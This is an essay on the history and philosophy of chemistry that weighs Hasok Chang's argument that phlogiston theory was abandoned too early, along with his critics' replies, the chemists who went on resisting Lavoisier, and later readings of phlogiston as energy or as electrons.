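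In 1793 Hermbstädt repeated the experiment with fresh calx, some of which his opponents had sent him, and showed that the oxygen weighed as much as the calx had lost. More than a dozen people watched, including doctors, physicists, civil servants and his opponents' own students. He offered to send his critics his calx so they could check his results, and published his findings in a widely read paper. The critics objected at first, but within months the wider community of chemists had accepted his results, and soon even the leading supporters of phlogiston did too.

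The German case shows how trust can help settle a dispute over facts, but it does less to settle the dispute over phlogiston. Cavendish, who believed in phlogiston at the time, had already said in 1784 that calx of mercury is mercury that has absorbed dephlogisticated air. A German chemist who came to trust Lavoisier's report of the experiment could have adopted Cavendish's explanation. Kusch would answer that trust in someone's results properly extends to their judgement of the field, which is plausible for a chemist with no time to study the dispute. He also says a full case for Europe would take a book, and offers Germany as a proof of concept.

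### Chang's answer

Chang replied to Kusch and Klein in "The Chemical Revolution revisited" (2015). He agreed with Klein that Lavoisier had not drastically changed what chemists thought the world was made of, but maintained that the two sides differed in their methods and standards. He accepted that social factors and the convenience of Lavoisier's system had helped it win, but denied that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust Lavoisier and his allies over the supporters of phlogiston. He argued that any account of the episode should leave room for individuals and local communities to decide differently.

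Chang has a good case on trust. Chemists who relied on reputation in the 1780s had to weigh Lavoisier's against those of Cavendish and Priestley, which were excellent. Trust can explain why most chemists chose one side, but it does not show that the rest were wrong to stay with the other. Kusch has separate objections to how Chang describes the two camps. Chang's replies to Kitcher, Pyle and Musgrave also hold to a degree. Weighing did not refute every version of phlogiston, counting substances proves little, and few predictions favoured Lavoisier alone.

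Chang's claim that there was no clear reason to prefer either theory is much weaker for 1790 than for 1784. It rests heavily on Cavendish's theory, and Blumenthal and Ladyman have shown that the published version was inconsistent. The claim can't be defended by saying that the two sides had different values, because the supporters of phlogiston wanted consistency too. In 1784 a well-informed chemist could reasonably have agreed with Cavendish that phlogiston explained things at least as well as oxygen did, but by 1791 that meant defending a theory that Cavendish had reportedly abandoned and nobody had repaired.

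## How fast did phlogiston disappear, and why did it not come back?

In 1796 Priestley, by then in exile in America, wrote that few revolutions in science had been as great, as sudden or as general as the victory of the new chemistry. Many historians have agreed. Robert Siegfried counted only twenty years from Lavoisier's first work on gases to when Kirwan gave up phlogiston, and Frederic Holmes wrote that everyone except Priestley eventually accepted the new chemistry.

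Chang thinks philosophers have failed to explain this sudden conversion because it never happened. He argues that many respected chemists still rejected Lavoisier's system, or accepted only parts of it, well after Lavoisier published his textbook in 1789. If he is right, the evidence may have left room for well-informed people to disagree. But a slow disappearance also makes it harder for him to argue that phlogiston was abandoned prematurely, because its able supporters would have had decades to show its worth.

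### The chemists who did not follow Lavoisier

Chang sorts the dissenters into three groups. Die-hards never gave up phlogiston. Fence-sitters looked for a compromise or declined to choose. New opponents recognized that Lavoisier's system had become established but thought it was already becoming outdated.

| Group | Names on Chang's 2010 list |
|---|---|
| Die-hards | James Hutton, Jean-André De Luc, Johann Christian Wiegleb, Joseph Priestley, Torbern Bergman, James Watt, Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Jean-Claude Delamétherie, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, Adair Crawford, Johann Friedrich Westrumb |
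| Fence-sitters | Pierre-Joseph Macquer, Henry Cavendish, Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, Lorenz Crell, Claude-Louis Berthollet, Johan Gadolin, Friedrich Gren, Jeremias Richter |
| New opponents | Count Rumford, George Smith Gibbes, Thomas Thomson, Johann Wilhelm Ritter, Humphry Davy |

De Luc believed that rain forms when atmospheric air turns into water, and he objected to Lavoisier's account of water because it was hard to reconcile with this belief. He kept in touch with Lavoisier's opponents in Göttingen and with Priestley's friends in Birmingham, among them the engineer James Watt. In Paris, Delamétherie followed Priestley's ideas and edited a prestigious journal, the *Journal de physique*. The German holdouts were more isolated. By 1796 most German chemists had either converted or stopped resisting, and according to the historian Karl Hufbauer they had virtually ostracized Wiegleb and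 Westrumb.

Lichtenberg, one of the fence-sitters, argued that chemists did not yet know enough to decide. He resented the new chemical names because they forced people to take sides too early. Chang also counts Berthollet as a fence-sitter because of his doubts about acids.

### Phlogiston alongside oxygen

Some chemists saw no need to choose between oxygen and phlogiston. In *Phlogiston After Oxygen*, Allchin finds that many of them used oxygen to explain weights and phlogiston to explain heat and light. His main example is Hutton, the Scottish geologist, who published two dissertations in 1792 and 1794 in reply to Lavoisier's textbook.

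Hutton ranked the discovery of oxygen among the greatest in physics. He agreed that when coal burns, its carbon joins with oxygen to form fixed air. But he thought the French theory didn't explain why burning coal also gives out so much light and heat. Hutton thought that plants store sunlight as phlogiston, and that coal, which comes from plants, releases it when burned. He did not expect a balance to detect phlogiston, and he complained about philosophers who refused to count anything weightless as a chemical element. His friend Joseph Black mostly used the French theory because he found it easy to apply, but he too remarked that it took "almost no notice of light".

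Even some of Lavoisier's supporters kept speaking of phlogiston. In *The ‘absolute existence’ of phlogiston*, Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who translated the new chemical names into English in 1788. St John accepted that the matter of fire comes from the air, not from the burning body, but insisted it was "still phlogiston". Antoine François de Fourcroy, who had helped Lavoisier devise the names, wrote as late as 1796 that chemists seemed to accept the old principle of fire and had merely renamed it caloric.

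St John and Fourcroy are weak evidence that phlogiston survived. They had given up Stahl's claim that burning bodies release phlogiston, so what they called phlogiston was Lavoisier's caloric. Hutton is better evidence, because his phlogiston was stored in the fuel and, unlike caloric, connected burning with sunlight and plants.

By 1796, Priestley still maintained that metals "part with something" when they calcine, but he no longer tried to define what it was. Boantza and Gal suggest that phlogiston's late defenders were protecting a whole way of doing chemistry, based on close acquaintance with the qualities of particular substances, which they feared Lavoisier's reliance on weighing would destroy. This makes their persistence easier to understand, but they could say almost nothing about the substance they were defending.

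### New opponents after 1800

In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel discovered invisible heating rays in sunlight, now called infrared, and described them as rays of caloric. Joseph Banks, the botanist and president of the Royal Society, congratulated him but advised him to write "radiant heat" instead. Banks warned that the word "caloric" would suggest Herschel had adopted a system of chemistry he had probably never examined. He added that all his friends thought the French system "already totters on its base". Herschel gladly changed the word.

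Chang takes the letter as a sign that historians have overestimated how secure Lavoisier's victory was. When Chang presented his argument to the British Society for the History of Science, Frank James, a historian at the Royal Institution in London, told Chemistry World that the idea of this third group of dissenters was fairly new.

Banks did not explain his remark. He may have had in mind Lavoisier's errors about acids and heat, or the growing support in London for the view that heat is a form of motion, which Rumford, Davy and Cavendish all held. Neither would have helped phlogiston much. If heat is motion, chemists need no fluid of heat, whatever they call it. Thomson criticized Lavoisier's theory of combustion but did not want phlogiston back.

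Electricity gave phlogiston a better chance. In the same year, Alessandro Volta described the first battery in a letter to Banks, who showed it to a London physician, Anthony Carlisle. Carlisle and the scientific publisher William Nicholson built a battery and passed its current through water. Hydrogen came off at one wire, and oxygen combined with the other wire. This seemed to confirm that water is a compound, but the wires were almost two inches apart, and Carlisle and Nicholson could not see why splitting water would make its two parts appear so far from each other.

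Ritter, a young German, turned this puzzle against Lavoisier. He proposed that the current does not split water at all, but combines with it in a different way at each wire:

water + negative electricity = hydrogen

water + positive electricity = oxygen

On this view, water is an element, and the two gases are compounds of it. This explains how the gases can form at wires some distance apart, since a different reaction can happen at each wire. Chang points out that if phlogiston is negative electricity, Ritter's theory closely matches the one Cavendish published in 1784, in which both gases were forms of water. Modern chemists also place a separate reaction at each wire, but they hold that both reactions break water up.

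Davy came closest to reviving phlogiston. He was about ten when Lavoisier's textbook appeared, and he later rejected almost every major part of it. He overturned Lavoisier's theory of acids by arguing that chlorine is an element and that muriatic acid contains only chlorine and hydrogen. He also tried out several systems of chemistry that included phlogiston. The historian David Knight reports that until at least 1810 people widely hoped or feared that Davy would restore the old theory. Gibbes, a doctor and lecturer in Bath, hoped he would. In 1809 Gibbes wrote that Davy had proved Lavoisier wrong, and he identified phlogiston with the principle at the negative side of the battery.

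Kusch mentions Siegfried's suggestion that Davy's interest in phlogiston was partly patriotic. Davy believed that a country's scientific glory was some measure of its strength, and during the wars with France he did not want chemistry to owe too much to the French. In 1807 he complained of the "imperial despotism of oxygen", adapting a common phrase about Napoleon. He dropped phlogiston soon after the war. A patriotic motive does not make an idea false, but Davy would have had a reason to keep phlogiston in peacetime if he had found it useful in the laboratory.

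### How many chemists resisted?

Kusch objects that a list of dissenters means little without the total number of chemists. The historian Carleton Perrin counted supporters and opponents of Lavoisier's system in France. Forty-five authors had accepted its central claims by 1789, and another 24 publicly supported them during the 1790s. Only six of the 75 authors, or 8%, went on resisting after 1789. Chang's examples are consistent with this, because he names just four French die-hards: Delamétherie, Lamarck, Antoine Baumé and Balthazar-Georges Sage.

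Kusch also questions several of the names. Bergman and Macquer died in 1784 and Scheele in 1786, so they are not evidence that resistance continued after 1789. Berthollet helped devise the new chemical names and published attacks on phlogiston, and Kusch asks who would count as a supporter of Lavoisier if Berthollet does not. Gadolin published the first Swedish-language textbook of Lavoisier's chemistry in 1798. The debate reached Germany and Sweden five to ten years later than France, so a chemist there who had not taken sides by 1790 was not necessarily resisting. With these chemists excluded, Kusch thinks Cavendish is the only important fence-sitter left, and he considers Cavendish's retreat from phlogiston a triumph for Lavoisier.

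That goes too far in Lichtenberg's case. He had a considered reason for not choosing, and his position outside the main circle of experimenters did not weaken it. Kusch's more serious objection is that opposing Lavoisier was not the same as supporting phlogiston. He accuses Chang of counting every point against one side as a point for the other. Chang himself says that most of the new opponents did not believe in phlogiston. Thomson and Rumford are evidence that Lavoisier's system never became a lasting orthodoxy, but not that phlogiston had a future.

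Chang grants that many chemists converted fully, at least for a time, and that Lavoisier's system came to dominate the textbooks. But he maintains that the victory was slow and incomplete, because many converts were half-hearted and a new generation of critics arrived before the old one had died out. Perrin, too, warned that dividing chemists into two camps oversimplified matters, since their attitudes to the new theory ranged from very sympathetic to hostile.

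The Berlin chemist Martin Heinrich Klaproth illustrates the problem. Kusch lists him among the leading supporters of Lavoisier who repeated the mercury experiment in the early 1790s. But Klein (2015), in *A Revolution that never happened*, describes a report on Lavoisier's textbook that the Prussian academy asked Klaproth to write in 1792. In it, he called phlogiston a hypothesis but said he could not decide between the two systems until he had instruments precise enough to repeat the synthesis of water. As far as anyone knows, he never did that experiment. He had accepted Lavoisier's system by 1807 at the latest, when he was teaching it.

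Chang is right that chemists took longer to change their minds than the usual story suggests, though few of them seem to have been working on phlogiston by the late 1790s. The slow change makes it harder to argue that they dropped the theory too early, because anyone who wanted to develop it had at least twenty years after Lavoisier's textbook to do so, and had the battery for half of that time. A defender of Chang could answer that a few scattered individuals cannot develop a theory the way a whole community can. That is a fair point about Wiegleb and Westrumb, whose colleagues shunned them, but less so about Davy, who was famous and had the Royal Institution's laboratory.

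### Principles and building blocks

Lavoisier and his allies promoted their chemistry with great skill. They spread its new names, founded a journal, the *Annales de chimie*, and had a strong hold on the Academy in Paris. Chang doubts that this explains why phlogiston disappeared for good. If phlogiston had only gone out of fashion, it should have returned after the Revolutionary government executed Lavoisier in 1794 and his circle slowly broke up. Later chemists did give up Lavoisier's theories of acids and heat. Yet phlogiston never regained wide support, although a few scientists saw merit in it, such as William Odling in 1871 and Gilbert Newton Lewis in 1926.

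Chang explains this by a slow change in chemists' idea of what a substance is. On the older view, which he calls principlism, a few active substances, such as phlogiston, give others their properties. On the newer view, compositionism, every substance consists of simpler components, all of equal standing, which chemists can track through a reaction by weight. Chang thinks compositionism was spreading long before Lavoisier, and he calls the rejection of phlogiston "a ripple riding on a large wave". The change was complete only when nineteenth-century chemists adopted a simplified version of John Dalton's atomic theory, in which everything is made of atoms of fixed weight.

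This explanation also accounts for what Lavoisier got wrong. He thought that oxygen made things acidic and caloric made them fluid, so both were principles in the old sense. Perrin argued that the first five entries in Lavoisier's table of simple substances (light, caloric, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen) were all principles. Later scientists abandoned caloric and the idea that oxygen makes things acidic, but they kept oxygen itself, which has weight and could serve as a building block.

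Kusch finds the explanation confusing. He does not see why compositionism should have favoured Lavoisier, who was partly a principlist, or why its rise should have destroyed the phlogiston theory, whose supporters were becoming more compositionist too. And if the best chemists of the day mixed the two views, others could hardly have used them to choose a side. Kusch prefers Siegfried's account, in which Lavoisier rebuilt older ideas about composition around exact measurement and the rule that weight is conserved. In that case, the trend towards compositionism was largely Lavoisier's own work.

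These objections are strong against the claim that compositionism was why chemists converted in 1790. They matter less to why phlogiston did not come back, because later chemists built their work on fixed atomic weights, regardless of who started the compositionist trend. Chang draws a similar distinction when he allows that Lavoisier and his friends may have brought phlogiston down while a greater force prevented its return.

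If Chang's explanation is correct, chemists may well have abandoned phlogiston too early. They would have lost interest in it because it did not suit their new idea of matter, whether or not it could still have answered questions about heat and light. Allchin similarly argues that chemists pursued the problems they could solve with a balance and neglected the rest, and he describes the Chemical Revolution as more a change of focus than a reversal of ideas. Focusing on weight was not necessarily a mistake, because chemists in the 1790s were in a position to answer questions about it. Allchin concedes that questions about what is now called energy were then much harder to make progress on.

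### Was there a revolution at all?

Klein rejects the division between principlists and compositionists. In her view, the supporters of phlogiston had been compositionists for decades, so Lavoisier caused no revolution.

Klein traces the change to the seventeenth century. Medieval and Renaissance chemists had thought that a few hidden elements were the causes of all natural substances and stood above them. Then chemists and metalworkers learned to make salts from acids and metals and recover the ingredients, and to do the same with alloys. They came to think that a compound contains ordinary substances that survive inside it. She calls this a "flat ontology" because the components are the same kind of thing as the compound.

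Some eighteenth-century chemists treated phlogiston as an ingredient like any other. In 1718 the French chemist Étienne François Geoffroy drew up a table showing which substances combine most readily with which. Klein points out that Geoffroy included phlogiston beside the acids and metals, and ranked it above the alkalis in its attraction to sulphuric acid. Later in the century, Bergman used chemical analysis to calculate how much phlogiston different metals contain.

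Lavoisier then reversed part of their classification. He treated metals as simple substances and calxes as compounds, whereas Stahl's followers had held the opposite. He did the same with sulphur, phosphorus and their acids, but still classed salts and alloys as compounds. Klein thinks chemists could change systems so easily because they only had to exchange two groups of substances. Klein adds that Lavoisier's system was more speculative, since it contained 27 simple substances that nobody had isolated, while the phlogiston system had only two, phlogiston and the matter of heat.

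If Klein is right, there was no separate phlogiston tradition to lose, and chemists gave up much less than Chang supposes. They removed one ingredient that nobody had isolated, kept their methods and most of their classification, and used caloric to explain much of what phlogiston had explained about fire. However, Klein also thinks Lavoisier's system won partly because it was easier to teach, so Chang can still argue that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early. That is a good reason for a profession to adopt a common system, but it is not evidence that phlogiston does not exist.

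Klein's account fits Geoffroy and Bergman better than it fits Hutton, whose phlogiston was a weightless form of sunlight that no chemist could expect to measure out like a metal or an acid. Weighing was least useful to chemists for pursuing his questions about where fuel gets its light and heat. If chemistry lost anything by dropping phlogiston, the loss was most likely in the study of these questions.

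## What did chemistry lose by dropping phlogiston?

In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang argues that when chemists dropped phlogiston, they threw away some good questions along with the answers they already had, and closed off research that might have led them sooner to energy and the electron. He grants that later scientists reached both by roundabout routes, so he is claiming that chemistry was delayed, not that it still lacks anything.

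### Why are metals alike?

Gold, copper, lead and iron differ in colour and hardness, but all of them shine, bend under a hammer, stretch into wire and conduct electricity. Supporters of phlogiston explained these shared properties by saying that all metals are rich in phlogiston. Chang says that by Lavoisier's time this explanation was close to common sense, and nobody treated the question as open.

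Lavoisier's chemistry had no replacement for phlogiston's explanation of why metals are alike. It counted metals as elements, so they had no shared ingredient that could make them alike. Chemists had explained burning as a gain of oxygen instead of a loss of phlogiston, but they couldn't similarly say that metals are alike because they lack oxygen, since pure sulphur and phosphorus also lack oxygen and don't resemble metals. In Chang's view, Lavoisier's side rejected the question more than the answer. Kuhn had used the example of metals before Chang, and philosophers now call this kind of loss a "Kuhn loss".

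Chang quotes the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who says that chemistry recovered an explanation of why metals are alike only after more than a hundred years, with the electron theory of metals. On that theory, the atoms of a metal release their outermost electrons into a common pool, which moves freely through the solid. These electrons carry current and reflect light. They also hold the atoms together in a way that lets one layer slide over another, so the metal bends instead of shattering. When the metal turns into a calx, oxygen captures the electrons and the shine disappears. The theory uses the same particles to explain both how metals burn and why they look alike, just as supporters of phlogiston had used a single ingredient for both.

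The resemblance is striking, but "metals are rich in phlogiston" explains very little by itself. It does connect some facts, because if one ingredient gives a metal all its typical properties, they should vanish together when the metal calcines, and charcoal should restore them together in lead, tin and copper. But Lavoisier could describe the same pattern by saying that charcoal removes oxygen.

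The explanation also fails to distinguish metals from other substances that contain phlogiston. Stahl thought charcoal was nearly pure phlogiston and that sulphur contained it too. Charcoal conducts electricity, but it is black and crumbles under a hammer, and sulphur doesn't conduct. If phlogiston makes lead shine and leaves sulphur dull, the difference must come from whatever the phlogiston has combined with, but the theory did not explain how. It also did not explain why copper conducts better than lead.

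So chemists lost a question here more than an answer, and physicists returned to it well before anyone discovered the electron. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that metals that conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, and that the ratio of the two conductivities is nearly the same for every metal. Paul Drude explained that ratio in 1900 with the new electron theory, and neither result depended on phlogiston.

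### Phlogiston as energy

William Odling, a leading theoretical chemist in Victorian Britain, argued in 1871 that the idea of phlogiston had been an early understanding of chemical energy. Physicists had established a generation earlier that energy changes form but is never created or destroyed. Odling thought Stahl's followers had recognized part of this when they saw that all combustible bodies share "a power or energy capable of being elicited and used", and that it can pass to a body that lacks it. On this reading, when charcoal reduces a calx, it gives the metal back its ability to burn.

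Odling took a formulation from the chemist Alexander Crum Brown, who said that a compound contains the substances that formed it, minus some potential energy. For example, 12 grams of carbon and 32 grams of oxygen form 44 grams of carbon dioxide and release about 394 kilojoules of energy as heat. Recovering the carbon requires supplying that energy again. A list of the ingredients and their weights balances, but it leaves out the energy.

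Odling called the older chemists' view and Lavoisier's view partial truths. The older chemists had supposed that a burnt body differs from the original only by a loss of energy, as ice differs from water, and so they missed the oxygen. Lavoisier found the oxygen but disregarded the energy. Odling judged that chemists needed Lavoisier's view more at the time.

Hutton, who thought of phlogiston as stored sunlight, came closest to the idea that Odling described. In *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*, Ball compares Hutton's "phlogiston cycle" to the carbon and energy cycles of modern earth science. Hutton also thought that buried coal fed a constant underground fire that powered volcanoes. This was wrong, but he had no way of measuring phlogiston that could have separated the mistake from his correct idea about stored sunlight.

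Chang adds that Lavoisier was wrong to say that a fire's energy came from caloric in oxygen gas, and never convincingly explained why the caloric in other gases does not make things burn. But Stahl was no more correct to say that the energy came from the fuel. Modern chemistry does not clearly favour either side, because the energy depends on the fuel and the oxygen together. Coal, wood and oil even release roughly the same heat per gram of oxygen consumed, partly because the bond between the two atoms in an oxygen molecule is weak.

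### Phlogiston as electrons

The American chemist Gilbert Newton Lewis, who proposed that atoms bond by sharing pairs of electrons, saw a different resemblance. Chemists had widened the word "reduction" from the recovery of metals to any gain of electrons, and they called the loss of electrons "oxidation", even where no oxygen took part. Lewis (1926), in *The Anatomy of Science*, remarked that chemists had first known these processes as phlogistication and dephlogistication. He thought the old account of them "essentially correct", because each involves the gain or loss of an "almost imponderable substance", the electron. (An electron has about 1/1,800 of the mass of a hydrogen atom.)

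Lewis believed phlogiston theory would have kept its good reputation if its supporters had said that a burning body gives its phlogiston to the oxygen of the air and then combines with that oxygen. But Cavendish's 1784 theory was very close to this, and chemists still dropped phlogiston.

The comparison with electrons can be tested on particular reactions. When zinc burns in oxygen, each zinc atom loses two electrons and each oxygen atom gains two:

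Zn → Zn²⁺ + 2e⁻

O + 2e⁻ → O²⁻

The charged atoms, or ions, attract each other and form zinc oxide. The electron transfer is not quite complete in the real solid, but the metal does lose something, as Stahl said, and it combines with oxygen, as Lavoisier said.

Zinc also burns in chlorine. The zinc atom again loses two electrons, and this time two chlorine atoms take one each:

Zn + Cl₂ → Zn²⁺ + 2Cl⁻

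Phlogiston does better here than Lavoisier's theory, which allowed combustion only in oxygen. If burning means losing phlogiston, zinc does the same thing in both gases. Scheele's name for chlorine, "dephlogisticated muriatic acid", also fits, because muriatic acid turns into chlorine by giving up electrons to the mineral pyrolusite. Chang also mentions Scheele's 1774 observation that the mineral dissolved only partly in acid, but completely when he added sugar, which he considered rich in phlogiston. In modern terms, the sugar supplies electrons that turn the mineral's manganese into a soluble form. Lavoisier's followers ignored these observations.

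Carbon is harder to fit because no electrons leave it when it burns. Each oxygen atom in carbon dioxide shares two pairs of electrons with the carbon atom, and the shared electrons lie somewhat nearer the oxygen. Chemists still say that carbon is oxidized because their bookkeeping convention assigns shared electrons to whichever atom attracts them more strongly. By that convention, carbon has lost four electrons.

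In *The Atom and the Molecule*, Lewis (1916) distinguished polar substances such as potassium chloride from nonpolar ones, which include most organic compounds. In 1926 he noted that the division into oxidation and reduction was "not absolute but only convenient", although on the next page he wrote as if electrons were always transferred. Sulphur, phosphorus, oil and hydrogen all share electrons with oxygen when they burn, as carbon does. Reading phlogiston as electrons therefore works best for metals and worst for the ordinary fuels that gave phlogiston its name.

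### Energy or electrons?

Odling and Lewis cannot both have identified the one thing phlogiston really was, because the number of electrons in a reaction and the energy it releases are different quantities. Two modern chemists argued over this in the *Bulletin for the History of Chemistry*. Leslie Woodcock had identified phlogiston with a measure of energy, the Gibbs potential of a material with respect to its oxide, which is roughly the maximum useful work obtainable when the material combines with oxygen. Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, objected that this made the theory too complicated and that the electron was a simpler comparison.

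Woodcock answered with a formula in *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage* (2006):

phlogiston = n × F × E

Here n is the number of electrons that each atom gives up, F is the electric charge on a standard quantity (a mole) of electrons, about 96,485 coulombs, and E is the voltage that the reaction could produce in a battery. Two metals can give up the same number of electrons at very different voltages, and then they contain very different amounts of "phlogiston". Standard modern values for four metals that form oxides at room temperature show how large the difference is:

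| Metal | Electrons per atom (n) | Voltage (E) | Energy, in kilojoules per mole of metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 2 | 1.66 | 320 |
| Lead | 2 | 0.97 | 188 |
| Copper | 2 | 0.67 | 130 |
| Mercury | 2 | 0.30 | 59 |

The four metals are equally rich in phlogiston when it is measured in electrons, but zinc has more than five times as much as mercury when it is measured in energy. The energy figures help explain why heat alone turns the red calx of mercury back into metal, while the calxes of zinc and lead need charcoal. The electron count explains how much oxygen each metal takes up. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word "phlogiston" for both quantities, so a modern reader can find either one in their work by choosing suitable examples.

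### What the theory got right about reactions

A more cautious case for phlogiston is that its supporters understood how reactions are related without knowing what moves in them. They saw that burning, calcination and breathing are one kind of process and that reduction is the reverse. Ladyman (2011) argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that phlogiston theory to some extent correctly described the causal structure of the world.

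Ladyman writes about a dispute over scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. Critics of realism point to successful theories that scientists later gave up, and realists often answer that the old terms still referred to real things. Ladyman thinks some central terms of phlogiston theory can be read that way, but he doesn't think realists need this reading to answer the critics. He prefers structural realism, the view that science makes lasting progress in describing the relations between objects, even when it is wrong about the objects themselves.

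The historian and philosopher William Whewell also observed, in the nineteenth century, that reversing the direction of the transfer generally turns a phlogiston explanation into an oxygen explanation. He took this as a sign of how far the phlogiston theory had advanced chemistry.

Bergman, for example, compared the phlogiston in different metals by measuring how much of each was needed to displace a fixed amount of silver from solution. About 30 parts of zinc replace 100 parts of silver, so he reasoned that these quantities contain equal amounts of phlogiston. A modern chemist would say that they give up equal numbers of electrons. But Lavoisier used the same kind of measurement just as successfully to work out how much oxygen the metals absorb.

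This makes Ladyman's reading difficult for Chang to rely on. If reversing the transfer preserves the pattern, then chemists kept the pattern when they moved to oxygen, and only what the reversal doesn't preserve can count as a loss. That includes the similarity of metals, the light and heat of fuels, and the similarity between burning in oxygen and burning in chlorine. The last is probably the best of the three for Chang, since phlogiston's supporters had a general idea of oxidation, while Lavoisier tied his to a single element.

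### The history that Chang imagines

Chang thinks that if chemists had gone on developing the idea of phlogiston, it would have split in two, and one half would have become the idea of energy. Someone puzzling over a weightless thing that passes from body to body might have discovered by the early nineteenth century that its total never changes. Scientists would now speak of the conservation of phlogiston and its many forms. Chang finds this no odder than keeping the name "oxygen" after giving up Lavoisier's theory of acids.

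The other half would have become the electron. Dalton taught chemists to think of atoms as unbreakable. Chang suggests that chemists who believed in phlogiston might have doubted this, or even gone straight to smaller particles. Their interest in flames might have led them to study what physicists now call plasma, a gas in which electrons have come loose from their atoms. He thinks they could have understood ions, solutions, metals and cathode rays (the beams of electrons in a vacuum tube) sooner, and perhaps radioactivity too. Kusch notes that Chang's list also includes the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

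In actual history, several people arrived at the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. Chang's alternative would thus have brought the conservation of energy forward by a few decades, and the discovery of the electron possibly by more.

The history of caloric is a rough test of whether keeping phlogiston would have led scientists to the idea of energy. Caloric was also a weightless fluid, and many scientists believed in it for another fifty years after 1790. They assumed that the total amount of caloric never changes. This assumption held them back, because friction produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing, which should be impossible if heat is a conserved fluid. Physicists reached the modern idea of energy only when they accepted that work can turn into heat and James Joule measured the rate of exchange. Caloric shows that scientists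 can study a weightless fluid for decades without discovering energy, though phlogiston might have been more useful because it connected heat with light, plants and fuel.

Chang's route to the electron has a different difficulty, because Dalton's atoms helped physicists find the electron. In the 1830s Michael Faraday showed that a given amount of electricity always releases the same weight of a given element from solution, and that the weights for different elements match the proportions in which they combine. In 1881 Hermann von Helmholtz argued that if elements consist of atoms, electricity must come in fixed units too. Chemists who skipped Dalton would have needed another way to reach that conclusion. Thomson also relied on good vacuum pumps, which nobody had in 1800, regardless of their views on phlogiston.

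### Who would have done the work?

Chang's imagined history requires chemists who believed in a weightless phlogiston. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, doubts that there would have been enough of them. Several prominent supporters identified phlogiston with inflammable air, or hydrogen, and he argues that this view was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. If chemists had kept phlogiston, they would probably have kept it as a name for hydrogen. Hydrogen is a gas with a measurable weight, and studying it under another name would not have led anyone to energy or electrons. He therefore considers the benefits Chang proposes unlikely and discusses other benefits and harms he finds more probable.

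One possible harm is that chemists would have gone on looking for hydrogen in metals, as Kirwan's theory required.

Chang has a partial answer, because he relies mainly on Cavendish's later theory, which no longer equated phlogiston with hydrogen. But Cavendish had no separate way to study the phlogiston he thought hydrogen contained; he could only experiment on gases, acids and metals.

In *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'* (2016), Hricko proposes that a scientific term refers to whatever scientists pick out by the operations they use to identify it. Chemists collected a gas from metals in acid and called it phlogiston, so the word sometimes referred to hydrogen. They performed no operation that singled out free electrons, so he thinks reading electrons into the word distorts the past. He seems right about what the word meant, but this does not settle what chemists might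 have discovered later, because people can start from a confused idea and refine it.

Hricko argues that chemists were rational to drop phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it, because reason sometimes permits more than one choice. On this view, Lavoisier's converts made no mistake, so Hricko concedes less than Chang wants. To show that phlogiston was dropped too early, Chang must show both that someone could reasonably have kept it and that chemistry lost benefits by dropping it.

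Kusch raises similar doubts about electricity. Chang points out that more than two dozen eighteenth-century authors linked it to phlogiston. Kusch replies that their ideas were "a very mixed bag". They disagreed about what electricity and phlogiston were, and most of their proposals conflicted with the views of Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley. He also finds Odling and Lewis unhelpful as witnesses, because each described in a few lines what phlogiston theory might ideally have been and ignored how varied it was.

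His best evidence is the case of the Dutch scientist Martinus van Marum (1750–1837), the most respected expert on the connection between phlogiston and electricity. Van Marum was the person most likely to see any great promise in that connection, but in 1785 he decided that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

Van Marum made that choice fifteen years before the battery was invented, however, so it is weak evidence of what phlogiston could have offered afterwards. Davy had the battery and still found no lasting use for phlogiston, so his case supports Kusch better.

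### How much can an imagined history prove?

The electron story requires four things to go right. Enough chemists would have had to prefer a weightless phlogiston to hydrogen, connect it with electricity in a consistent way, build instruments good enough to test the connection, and do all this before 1897. If each step were as likely as not, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the whole story could be improbable even if each step sounds plausible.

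The case for phlogiston looks stronger than it should because Odling and Lewis, with hindsight, picked out from its supporters' many beliefs the ones that resembled the science of their own day. They left out the claims that phlogiston was naturally light and that heat was a compound of phlogiston and fire air. A chemist in 1790 could not have known which of these ideas to keep. Merz (1906) concluded that phlogiston theory contained a germ of truth that nobody could then put into definite terms. If so, further work might have produced more versions of the theory without a better way to choose between them.

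An imagined history in which chemists kept phlogiston also has to include the drawbacks. Hricko's earlier draft, *Phlogiston as a Case Study of Scientific Rationality* (2014), considers how keeping phlogiston could have slowed science as well as helped it. Chemists working on a weightless substance would have had less time to analyse compounds, and the study of combining weights led to the atomic theory and later to Helmholtz's argument about electricity.

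None of this affects the smaller losses, which do not depend on an imagined history. In the 1780s and 1790s, chemists stopped asking why metals are alike, and Lavoisier's followers dismissed Scheele's observations on chlorine. The new chemistry was therefore narrower than the old in some respects. We can only guess how much sooner anyone would have answered the neglected questions if chemists had kept phlogiston.

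Chang's larger claim would be much stronger if historians could point to a chemist who believed in weightless phlogiston, planned an experiment that Lavoisier's system gave no reason to try, and dropped the experiment because phlogiston had fallen out of favour. Neither Hutton nor Davy is such a chemist, since Hutton proposed no way of measuring his phlogiston and nobody stopped Davy from experimenting.

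## How can a scientific community give up an idea too early?

A scientific community can lose a line of research without anyone forbidding it, if each researcher moves to whatever looks more promising at the time. Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists in a mature field normally work within a single paradigm, a shared set of assumptions, methods and model problems. They keep to it until they meet difficulties they cannot resolve, and then most of them move to a new one. Kuhn judged progress above all by how well a field solves problems.

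Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, argues that progress of this kind usually closes off other lines of research, so that a field loses both knowledge it had and knowledge it could have gained. This raises an awkward question for Kuhn about whether the winning paradigm solves more problems because it is better or because people stopped working on the loser. Suppose two theories each explain twenty things in 1790. All the chemists choose one, and by 1830 it explains two hundred, while the other still explains twenty. Comparing them in 1830 is unfair because only the chosen theory has had forty more years of work.

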